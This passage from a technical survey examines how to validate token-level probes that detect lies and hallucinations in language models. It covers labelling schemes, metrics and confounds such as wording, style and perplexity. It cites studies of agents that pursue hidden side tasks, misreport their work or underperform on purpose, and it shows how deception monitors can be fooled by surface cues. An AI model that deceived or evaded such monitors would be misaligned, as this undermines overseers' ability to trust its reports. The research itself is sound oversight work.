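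3. A token gets the label 1 from an annotator if it overlaps a marked fragment, and 0 otherwise.
4. A weighted average over the annotators gives each token a final label between 0 and 1.
5. Training gives extra weight to the wrong tokens, which are rare.

The detectors in that work are small language models fine-tuned for the task, but the same labels could train a linear probe.

#### The exact answer token

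Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, use a narrower label. They define the exact answer tokens as those whose modification changes whether the answer is correct, whatever text comes afterwards. In the Australian example, the exact answer is "Sydney", because replacing it with "Canberra" makes the answer correct, while replacing "large" doesn't affect correctness. In practice a language model finds these tokens, and *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that GPT-4o does so with 96.62% accuracy.

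Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes at several positions to predict whether an answer was wrong. These are the AUROCs for two small open models on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and maths problems:

| Position of the probe | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
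| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The exact answer was the best position every time, though on trivia with Llama the gain over the last token was only 0.02. However, each position had its own probe, so the results show where information about errors is easiest to read, but not that a single probe run over the whole response would score high at the answer and low everywhere else.

#### Entities in long answers

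A long answer contains many claims, so it has no single answer token. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead label entities, such as names, dates and citations, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Claude 4 Sonnet marks each entity in an answer and uses web search to check whether it can find support for that entity. Every token in an entity takes that entity's label, and all other tokens count as negative.

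Even an entity can be too coarse a unit. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss that depends only on the highest score within each entity. This term trains the probe to give a high score to at least one token in a false entity and low scores to every token in a supported one. Training starts with the ordinary token-by-token loss and gradually shifts to the new term.

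On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe separated false entities from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71. Adding small trainable modules to the language model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90 but changed the model itself. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples did not close the gap.

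The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. The researchers also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling procedure caught 80.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

All of this work concerns hallucination rather than lying, so the labels don't show what the model believed. Entity labels also work less well when the entities are real and only the claimed relation between them is false, as in "Sydney is the capital of Australia." Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their annotator sometimes marks a whole phrase when it can't attribute the error to one entity. Misleading omissions can't be labeled this way because there are no words to mark.

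#### A small experiment with token labels

An informal experiment published online in 2025 compared copied labels with token labels, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence with "London". A second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, marked the false tokens in some of the wrong answers. The researcher discarded annotations that were incomplete or marked nothing, which left about 100 pairs.

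The experiment trained four logistic-regression probes on activations from one layer:

| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean activation of each answer | Separated right from wrong answers well, but its token scores were diffuse or highlighted the wrong words |
| Last token of each answer | Much the same |
| Every token, with the answer's label copied to it | Performed badly |
| Every token, with its own label | Mostly highlighted only the false words |

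The mean-activation probe gave its highest score to the same token in the right and the wrong answer of a pair, so that token can't have been the error. The probe with token labels missed the errors in two of the displayed examples, about Warsaw and Sofia, and had trouble with names that span several tokens. It classified whole answers better than the mean-activation probe did, although the two were tested on different examples.

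This evidence is encouraging but weak. The researcher judged localisation by looking at a few lightly selected examples, and a quick test on sentences in another format gave mostly poor results. The answers were also off-policy, because Claude wrote them.

### A lie can start before the false word

Even a perfect annotation of "Sydney" doesn't determine which tokens should score high. A language model computes each new token from the activations at the tokens before it. When the model writes its own reply, it chooses "Sydney" at "is", one token before the annotated word, and it may have settled on a lie much earlier. The activations at a later token, "harbour", can still encode that the model has just said something false.

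Orgad and colleagues found some signs of these patterns in their work on errors. Their probes did well immediately after the prompt and worse as the response went on. Performance peaked at the exact answer and later recovered somewhat towards the end of the response. They suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question.

So there are several defensible ways to label the same sentence:

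| What a 1 means | The capital of Australia | is | Sydney | , a large harbour city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This word makes the claim false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The next word will make the claim false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The reply has made a false claim by now | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The reply contains a lie somewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Which token to label as the lie depends on how the probe will be used. Someone who wants to stop a lie before it reaches the user needs a warning at "is". An investigator who wants to question the model about a particular claim needs the score to peak at "Sydney". A probe that does one of these jobs perfectly will look one token off when tested against labels made for the other.

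*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that some truth probes give confident scores to tokens that come before the statement has claimed anything, and counts this as a failure. That seems right for a sentence someone else wrote, but if the model is writing the sentence itself, the early score could reflect an ending it has already chosen.

Word order also complicates token labels. In "The human heart has two chambers", the number is wrong, but a reader who has only reached "two" can't know that, because the sentence could continue with "atria". An annotator who reads the whole sentence can label "two" as false, but a probe can learn that label only if the activation at "two" already contains information about what comes next, which is more plausible in on-policy text.

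Signals can also fade within a false phrase. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used model answers in which annotators had marked the hallucinated spans, typically six to eight tokens long. Their detectors used the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. The best detector was entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. It separated the first token of a hallucinated span from ordinary tokens with an AUROC near 0.8, but for later tokens the AUROC was barely above 0.5. Whether lies show the same pattern is an open question, because a model may assign high probability to each token of a lie.

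### Measuring whether the scores point at the lie

#### Overlap with the annotated span

To compare a probe with an annotation, set a threshold, collect the tokens that score above it, and count how many of them the annotator marked. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that belong to the lie. Recall is the share of the lie's tokens that the probe flagged. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

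If a probe flags "is", "Sydney" and "harbour", and the annotation covers only "Sydney", precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. Flagging all 11 tokens would give an F1 of 0.17, a useful baseline to report.

A probe that fires only where a lie begins gets a low F1 score. If it flags only the first of seven annotated tokens, it has perfect precision, a recall of 1/7 and an F1 of 0.25, even though it fired in the right place. Researchers should therefore decide before testing whether one hit per span is enough, and whether the token just before the span counts as a hit.

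The test also needs responses that contain no lies. Min and colleagues report F1 on maths solutions with errors and the share of tokens correctly left unflagged in solutions without them. On one benchmark, their smallest detector had an F1 of 64 out of 100 and left 95% of tokens in the error-free solutions unflagged. Before training, the same model scored 10 and 99%, so a good result on error-free text means little by itself. The annotations also limit the achievable score. GPT-5 reached an F1 of only 87 on the solutions with errors, although the reference labels averaged its own annotations with another model's.

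#### AUROC within each response

Overlap depends on a threshold, and AUROC does not. For a response r, let L be the set of tokens in the lie and N the set of all its other tokens. The within-response AUROC is

A_r = (1 / (|L| × |N|)) × Σ (1 if s_i > s_j, ½ if s_i = s_j, 0 otherwise)

where the sum runs over every pair of a token i in L and a token j in N. It is the chance that a random token from the lie outscores a random token from the rest of the same response. Averaging A_r over responses gives the overall figure. Honest responses have no L, so they drop out.

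The invented scores below show why this matters. Each response has five tokens, and the lie, where there is one, is at token 3.

| Response | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying A | 3.0 | 2.0 | **2.5** | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Lying B | 1.0 | 2.0 | **1.5** | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Honest C | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Honest D | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

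Both lying responses have higher mean scores than both honest ones, so the AUROC between responses is 1. But in each lying response, A and B, the lie scores higher than only two of the four other tokens, so the within-response AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. A display of response A would highlight its first and last tokens, which are unrelated to the lie. Something present throughout the response, such as an instruction to lie, could produce scores like these.

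Pooling the tokens of all four responses does not solve the problem. Pairing each of the two lie tokens with each of the 18 other tokens gives 36 pairs, and the lie token scores higher in 28 of them, so the token-level AUROC is 0.78. This is weak evidence of localisation because it comes almost entirely from comparing lying responses with honest ones.

A published AUROC for tokens or spans therefore needs careful interpretation. Obeso and colleagues score only annotated entities, so their 0.87 does not measure how well the probe works on the words between them. Snel and Oh compute AUROC within each response as well as over the whole dataset. The within-response averages follow the same trend as the dataset-wide figures, but the AUROC for the first hallucinated token varies widely between responses. An average of 0.5 could likewise combine responses where the probe scores the lie's tokens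 higher than the rest with responses where it scores them lower, so the spread is worth reporting.

Some metrics with similar names compare whole responses, so they don't test whether a probe locates the lie within a response. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a "within-example" AUROC, the chance that a deceptive response outscores a truthful response to the same scenario. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question. Both controls are useful because they remove differences between scenarios or questions.

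#### Moving the lie

Another check is to rewrite the sentence so that the lie falls somewhere else. In "Sydney, a large harbour city, is the capital of Australia", nothing is false until the last few words. If the probe still peaks at "Sydney", it is responding to the name or to its early position, and position effects need separate tests. Comparing the peak in matching true and false answers, as in the Qwen experiment, is an easier version of this check.

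The researcher who ran that experiment also suggested shifting the labels instead, each along by one token, and retraining the probe. If the probe learns the shifted labels just as well, its success with the original ones is weak evidence that the model represents "this word is false" at the exact token originally labeled.

A probe that fails all of these tests may still be good at detecting lying responses. *CORTEX* (2026), which detects hallucinated tokens, scores each answer by its highest-scoring token and gets competitive results on whole answers. It also suggests that judging whole answers may require broader signals than any single token provides.

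### How little deception research has tested this

Almost no published work directly validates token-level scores for deception. The coloured display in *Probing and Steering*, for example, uses a truncated true statement, so there is no false word to check the scores against.

*Telling FIBS* comes closest to testing whether probes can locate deception, although its unit is a step of an agent's work rather than a token. Some of its agents have a hidden side task, and a judge model marks the steps that serve it. The first marked step (the onset) and every later step count as positive, even if a later step is harmless. Earlier steps and all steps of honest runs count as negative. These labels suit the probes, which, after each step, score the model's answer to a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". Once the side task has begun, the true answer stays "yes".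 The probes can therefore show roughly when the misconduct started, but they are not built to show which later steps belong to it or which words in a report are false.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that misreport their work on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. Some of its training dialogues have the deceptive turns and text spans marked, which would allow a finer test. The probes score every token the agent wrote, but the published results are for whole runs, each represented by its highest token score. For explicit false claims, the AUROC is 0.979, from 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. The AUROC would be the same if the highest score in a deceptive run fell on an honest sentence ten turns before the false one.

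## Testing whether the score follows wording, topic or style

A probe can give its highest scores to the false words because of their wording, topic or style rather than because they are false. If the lies in a dataset contain more denials, more villains or higher stakes than the honest replies, any of these features predicts the label, and a probe can use it to fit the data. A test set with the same imbalance won't expose the problem.

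### How a single phrase can separate the classes

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found a clear case in Liars' Bench. In one part of its Harm Pressure data, a model sees a hazardous question that it is able to answer and has to say whether it knows the answer. Llama 3.3 70B told 139 lies, and 125 of them were denials such as "I do not know the answer." Only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies were denials. Now take a detector that scores every denial 1 and everything else 0. For a yes-or-no feature like this,

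AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of lies with the feature − share of honest replies with it)

which here comes to ½ + ½ × (0.899 − 0.068) = 0.916. The detector uses no activations and no information about what the model knows.

Al Zami and colleagues also built a probe that behaves almost exactly like this detector. They had the model play some characters who deny things they know and others who are honest, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. They set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. The probe flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and 0% of the honest replies that claimed to know the answer. Its balanced accuracy was still 0.91, because honest denials are rare in this data.

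Several checks can catch such a failure, and each rules out something different:

| Check | Good result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier on the same data | It does much worse than the probe | Individual words as the whole explanation | Word order, tone, context |
| Lies and honest replies with the same words | The probe still separates them | The wording of the reply | The wording of the prompt |
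| Random labels | The probe predicts the real labels much better | Memorised words | Any cue that really accompanies lies |
| Topics and styles absent from training | AUROC holds up | Cues peculiar to the training topics or styles | Cues that lies share everywhere |
| Honest text that resembles deception | Few false alarms | The features this text shares with lies | Features it lacks |

### A classifier that sees only words

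A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word occurs, ignoring word order, and fits a weight to each count. The researcher trains it on the same examples as the probe and tests it on the same held-out data. If the classifier does as well as the probe, that test set can't show that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. Equal scores don't prove that the probe relies on vocabulary, since two detectors can reach the same score in different ways. If the classifier scores near chance, individual words can't explain the probe's success, though phrases and tone still might.

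The classifier's input should contain everything that could have influenced the activations, including the system prompt. This matters a great deal for the instructed-pairs probe, because its two training instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest, use different words. A classifier that counts words therefore separates the training data perfectly when its input includes the prompt.

Studies of other kinds of probe give mixed results on whether a classifier using only word statistics can match a probe. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared probes for malicious prompts with naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, using counts of single words and word pairs. Naive Bayes nearly matched the probes, with accuracies from 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) ran a similar check on a probe for conversations where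 a lot is at stake, and its best word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation data.

Comparing a probe with a bag-of-words classifier is more informative when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a query requires. On ordinary queries, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 94% accurate and a bag-of-words classifier 83%. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the bag-of-words classifier's to 39%. Classifiers using short phrases or sentence embeddings did no better than the bag-of-words classifier. The probe therefore used some information beyond surface cues, but its 34-point drop suggests that those cues had also contributed to its accuracy on ordinary queries.

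Another language model is a poor substitute for a word-count baseline. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes on arguments that Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote for right and wrong answers, and compared the probes with GPT-4o reading the same text. GPT-4o may know the right answer, so its success wouldn't show that the wording gives the label away. To test reliability, the researchers also repeatedly found a direction that predicts the label, removed it from the activations and trained again. They found between 20 and nearly 100 such directions in the larger models, but some of these could reflect tone, topic or vocabulary.

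### Lies and honest replies with the same words

To hold the wording constant, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They compared each probe with 1,000 random directions scored on the same replies, because even a random direction will separate two groups somewhat if their activations differ for any reason. All the results below come from the model's middle layer.

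| Direction | AUROC on identical replies |
|---|---|
| Three contrasts between deceptive and honest characters | 0.712 to 0.721 |
| Top of the range for random directions (97.5th percentile) | 0.733 |
| Instructed-pairs probe | 0.779 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.793 |

The character contrasts did no better than good random directions, which supports the suspicion that they were tracking denials. The instructed-pairs probe passed, but at the 1% threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies in the full dataset.

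The knowledge direction is a probe designed for this problem. Al Zami and colleagues asked 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details about real places. They wrote the same denials of knowledge into the model's reply after every question, so the denials were false for the first set and true for the second. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. On Mistral, it again scored higher than random directions on identical replies (0.840 against 0.755). On Qwen, it scored only slightly higher (0.602 against 0.584). On Gemma, it scored lower (0.585 against 0.622), but that test had only 34 lies.

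Even when the replies are matched, the questions can still differ. A text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so a topic cue could still have shaped the knowledge direction. Prompts can also affect the activations over a reply that has no relevant content. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted replies that state nothing true or false about the matter in question, and probes trained to separate honest from deceptive instructions could still do so from the activations over those replies. On the model's own replies in a deception game, such probes did not rank actual lies consistently.

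A test within one model cannot match both the prompt and the reply, because identical text produces identical activations and any probe would then give both cases the same score. Al Zami and colleagues instead ran two versions of a model on the same transcripts, using the Llama version of the Gender Secret organism from Liars' Bench and the original Llama. A knowledge direction built inside the organism separated its lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.861. The original Llama gave only 0.629 on the same transcripts, so the text alone does not account for the result. However, the margin over random directions was small, since they reached 0.824, and the test failed on the Mistral version of the organism.

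#### Removing the wording

Another approach is to remove the suspected cue from the probe. Let u be a direction of length 1 that separates denials from assertions. The probe

w′ = w − (w·u) u

no longer changes its score when an activation moves along u. On the full dataset of knowledge reports, this correction took the knowledge direction from an AUROC of 0.865 to 0.349. On the identical replies it made almost no difference (0.793 to 0.792). The high score on the full dataset had therefore depended on wording, and Al Zami and colleagues count only the word-matched results as evidence.

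Researchers can also remove the cue from the text. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words reduced the AUROC of probes for malicious prompts from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the probes then usually scored malicious prompts lower than the others. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias, and found that AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points after filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning. A drop like this is harder to interpret than a failure on matched replies, because the deleted text may contain evidence that a sound detector should use.

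*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which studies probes for moral content, lists three tests that would be easy to adapt to lies. The first is to hold out every training pair that contains a certain word, such as "betray", and test the probe on those pairs. The second is to paraphrase the test set while keeping its meaning. The third is to construct pairs in which a cue word does not appear with its usual label.

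### Training on random labels

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise which words went with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right in a new sentence only by recognising the word and having memorised its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

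| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

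One way to test a deception probe trained on single tokens is to train a second probe on random labels. Each distinct word is randomly labelled "deceptive" or "honest" and keeps that label wherever it appears. If the second probe predicts these labels well on new text, the original probe may have memorized a score for each word.

A probe can score high on selectivity without detecting lying. The probe that flagged denials could easily do this, because its score follows a cue that accompanies lies but doesn't help predict random labels. Shuffling the labels of whole responses is an even weaker test. A shuffled label has no connection to a new response, so the control should score about 0.5 whatever the real probe has learned. A higher score mostly suggests that near-duplicates appear in both the training and the test data.

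A more useful control targets a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would help a model answer directly. Activations from earlier positions in the chain helped more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position. One control shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes outscored this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

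The same design would test whether the score follows topic. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of replies about weapons and about cooking, and 80% of the weapons replies and 20% of the cooking replies are lies. Shuffling the labels within each topic preserves those shares, so a control probe can reach an AUROC of 0.8 by recognising the topic. If the real probe also scores 0.8, its score is no evidence that it detects anything beyond topic.

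*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks always give a word the same tag, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. This makes the control an artificial task on which a pure memoriser performs best. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompting method scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. It seems safer to use selectivity to compare probes than to treat it as a pass mark.

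### New topics and styles

Testing on new topics, as Azaria and Mitchell did with their truth classifier, rules out cues specific to the training topics. A probe can still pass this test by relying on a cue that accompanies lies on every topic, or on the style of a dataset whose examples all came from the same template.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, varied the style, using four sizes of Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion parameters. On clean data, where a system prompt asks for honest or deliberately false answers to factual questions, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size. They collapsed when the style changed. Kumar then added varied styles to the training data and tested on styles the probes had not seen. A published summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* gives these averages:

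| Training data | Test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | Neutral style | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Neutral style | Eight other styles, such as pirate, Shakespearean and slang | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral style and four others | The remaining four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The probe on the largest model went from perfect separation to guessing because its original training data was too narrow for it to find a signal that holds across styles. The recovery shows that the activations still separated the two classes, which is evidence against the idea that deception becomes harder to detect as models grow. The last two rows use different sets of styles, so they don't measure the gain exactly, but an increase of nearly 0.5 is too large for that to matter much.

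Kumar's analysis of the activations suggests why narrow data is a problem. A single main component of variation gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more components recovered most of the signal. Training can therefore produce a probe that relies on any of several weak features, some of which may work only in one dataset. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* similarly reports that the directions its deception probe weighted most heavily appeared to encode surface features of the training source.

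What the probe detects across styles may still not be lying. All the main comparisons rely on system prompts, and according to the summary, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may not contain a lie, because the models sometimes answered correctly after an instruction to lie. A perfect lie detector would score those answers like honest ones. If q is their share, and ties count half, its AUROC would be

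1 − q/2

which is between 0.80 and 0.86 for these values of q. The measured 0.998 is well above that. On those figures, the clean-data probe followed the instruction to lie more closely than it followed lying, and nothing in the style test would correct this.

### Whether the score is only uncertainty

Kumar also tested whether the probe was registering uncertainty rather than deception. A question usually has one honest answer but many false ones, so when a model is told to answer falsely, its probabilities for the next token may be more spread out (higher entropy). A probe that registered only this uncertainty would still appear to detect lies.

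The first test is to correlate the probe's scores with entropy. The second, residualisation, subtracts whatever entropy can predict:

s′ = s − (a + cH)

Here H is the entropy, and a and c come from a linear regression of the scores on it. If the probe mostly measures entropy, the corrected score s′ should separate lies from honest answers much less well than s. The strongest correlation Kumar found was 0.454, which leaves about four fifths of the variance unexplained. Residualisation lowered AUROC by at most 0.004, which shows that the separation did not depend on entropy.

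Residualisation removes only the linear relationship with entropy, so a nonlinear one could remain. The result also concerns uncertainty about the output, which is different from how probable the text itself is.

### Honest text that resembles deception

The previous checks compare lies with honest replies that are meant to resemble them. A stress test uses honest examples chosen because the probe might wrongly flag them as deceptive.

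Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), which introduced the instructed-pairs probe, reports that the probe fired far more on honest replies in deceptive settings than on ordinary replies unrelated to deception. The probe may therefore partly detect text about deception.

An earlier informal experiment, published online, tested whether a detector based on the honesty direction of Zou and colleagues responds only to lies. It used Mistral 7B and requests such as "Tell me a lie about the Eiffel Tower". The detector separated these lies from facts well, but it also responded to fiction, correct computer code and the model's explanations that a popular belief was a misconception. When the researcher filled in the model's answer to "Do you like dogs?", the detector responded to "No" but not to "Yes". The researcher concluded that it might respond to anything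 other than factual recall.

Adding fiction to the training data as a second kind of honest example stopped the false alarms on fiction, but only for a logistic-regression probe. The false alarms on reasoning problems remained. Passing a stress test after training on similar examples is therefore weak evidence of how a probe will handle other kinds of honest text.

#### The tests by Gupta and colleagues

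Gupta and colleagues ran the most systematic stress tests. They tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B: the instructed-pairs probe and the role-play probe, which was trained on scenes in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

They built the honest examples in two ways. For some, they kept the format of the instructed pairs, with a fact for the model to complete, but replaced the instruction to deceive with a harmless one, such as to be sarcastic or to speak as a medieval peasant. For others, they took deceptive replies from the role-play scenes and gave the model an innocent reason to repeat them, as an actor, an editor or a translator. They averaged the scores of all the tokens in each reply. Because every example counts as honest, any reply the probe flags is a false positive.

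| Honest text | Is the published sample false? | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Literally, but the intended meaning is true | 87% to 100% |
| "Wrong answers only" | Yes | 87% to 100% |
| Counterfactual | No sample published | 87% to 100% |
| Recital of a scripted excuse | Yes, within the scene | 87% to 100% |
| Medieval peasant | Yes | 4% for the instructed-pairs probe, 96% for the role-play probe |
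| Visiting alien | No | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase of a deceptive line | The line is false, the task is honest | Below 36% |
| Spanish translation of a deceptive line | The line is false, the task is honest | Below 36% |

The role-play probe raised more false alarms than the instructed-pairs probe on every set. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false content or text related to deception, and do not detect intent to deceive.

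The conclusion about intent is well supported, since nobody in the game or the recital is trying to mislead anyone.

The case against using the probes to detect falsehood is much weaker, because most of the texts that set them off are false. The sample from the game describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for flamenco-dancing vines, which a falsehood detector should flag. The alien set also fits this pattern, since the alien in the published sample correctly says that Russia is the largest country on Earth, and the false positive rate on that set was low. Someone who only wants to find false statements could count several of these false positives as successes.

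The two probes score the medieval peasant's replies differently. In the sample reply, the peasant says that the human eye can see evil spirits. The role-play probe flagged 96% of such replies, as a falsehood detector would, while the instructed-pairs probe flagged 4%. The instructed-pairs probe therefore can't be responding to every false statement. Its low rate is consistent with detecting lies, since a peasant who believes in evil spirits isn't lying, but the probe also flagged sarcasm and recitals, so it doesn't detect only lies. Its score may depend on what the character believes, but that needs separate tests.

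The low rates for paraphrase and translation have several possible explanations. The sample replies surround the deceptive line with honest remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version of the response", and averaging over all tokens dilutes the line's score. Most of the translations are in Spanish, and the change of language may also affect the score. Scoring only the line's tokens and adding a recital in Spanish would help separate these explanations.

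Gupta and colleagues give neither the threshold nor the number of examples in each set, which makes the rates hard to compare with other work. An unusual style might raise all scores, including those of real lies. The false positive rate could then reach 100% at the old threshold even if every real lie still scored higher than every honest example in the same style. Reporting the AUROC between sarcastic honest replies and sarcastic lies would show whether a new threshold could fix the problem. Gupta and colleagues limit their claim to the probes and conditions they tested. Other training data, probe designs or model families might give different results, and they aimed to show fragility, not to assess probes in general.

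### Improbable text and text from other writers

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the text before it. True statements tend to be more probable than false ones, both because they are common in the training text and because developers train models to be honest. A probe may therefore respond to text that the model finds surprising. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_t)

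where p_t is the probability of token t and n is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of ½, the perplexity is 2, and rarer text has a higher value.

There is some direct evidence that surprising text affects classifiers of this kind. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, truthfulness classifiers got worse as the altered statements became less probable. In the experiment on Mistral 7B, the detector reacted little to a simple sum about spending 3 of 10 dollars. Its scores changed when the invented word "qubiots" replaced "dollars", although the model still answered correctly.

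To test for this confound, a researcher has to make the lies more probable than the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* did so by showing Llama 3.3 70B a series of wrong answers, along with a scoring rule that rewards them, before the test question. The model then expected another wrong answer. These are some of the AUROCs for separating true from false answers:

| Probe | AUROC when the false answer is more probable |
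|---|---|
| Instructed-pairs probe | 0.399 |
| Zou and colleagues' honesty direction | 0.588 |
| Role-play probe | 0.720 |
| Truth probe trained on bare factual statements | 0.982 |
| Follow-up probe ("Did you lie?") | 1.000 |

The instructed-pairs probe did worse than guessing, so it tended to give the probable falsehoods lower deception scores than the improbable truths. Probability may not be the only cause, because the scoring rule that makes wrong answers likely also means that the model complies by writing them. A probe that tracks compliance would fail in the same way.

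The paper's own probe was designed to avoid the confound. Part of its training data consists of yes-or-no questions with a system prompt that tells the model to give the wrong answer. The model gives that answer a probability above 99%, but the labels are still based on which answer is true. This probe scored 1.000 on the likelihood test, as it should after training against this cue.

Off-policy text, which is written by a person or another model, raises the same concern because it may contain phrases that the probed model would rarely choose. If the lies in a dataset are off-policy and the honest replies are on-policy, a probe can separate them solely by how unlikely the text is under the model. Even if all the text is off-policy, the probe learns from activations that may differ from those the model has when it writes its own lies. Al Zami and colleagues cite Kirch and colleagues (2026)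 for the finding that probes perform worse when trained on text the model did not generate.

The identity of the model that wrote the text can also be a confound. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, trained a detector on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text, to find models that were underperforming on purpose. It caught 89% of cases when the data mixed several models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest text came from the same model. It had learned to tell the models apart, and could distinguish two models even when both were honest. The detector didn't use activations, but a probe trained on lies by one model and honest replies by another could learn the same shortcut.

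Having the probed model write both the lies and the honest replies removes the difference in authorship but not the other confounds. Anthropic collected on-policy lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to detect them. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie seen in training but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. These detectors were fine-tuned models, so the figures may not carry over to linear probes, but they make it unlikely that lie detectors fail only because their training text is off-policy.

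## Testing whether the score follows position, length or format

A token's position can still affect its score when the lies and honest replies use matched words. The last token of a sentence can have a very different activation from the first, whatever the sentence claims, and the probe can score the two differently as a result. A display that colours tokens by score can therefore highlight a full stop, or grow redder towards the end of a reply, even when the model is telling the truth throughout.

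### What a score can carry over from other tokens

Attention, a step in each layer, mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's activation. Suppose the model that emptied the safe writes "The safe was already empty. I checked it at nine", and the second sentence is true. A high score at "nine" could come from the prompt, from the false first sentence, or from another lie the model is about to write.

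The two-persona display in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* showed the prompt's influence. Evidence for the influence of earlier sentences comes from *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), which used small transformers as a toy model of truth. The transformers read two short statements in a row. In a three-layer version, the second layer copied a signal for whether the first statement was true onto the subject of the second. A probe applied to that later token would therefore measure the truth of the earlier statement. Nobody has shown the same copying for lies in a large model, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to truth.

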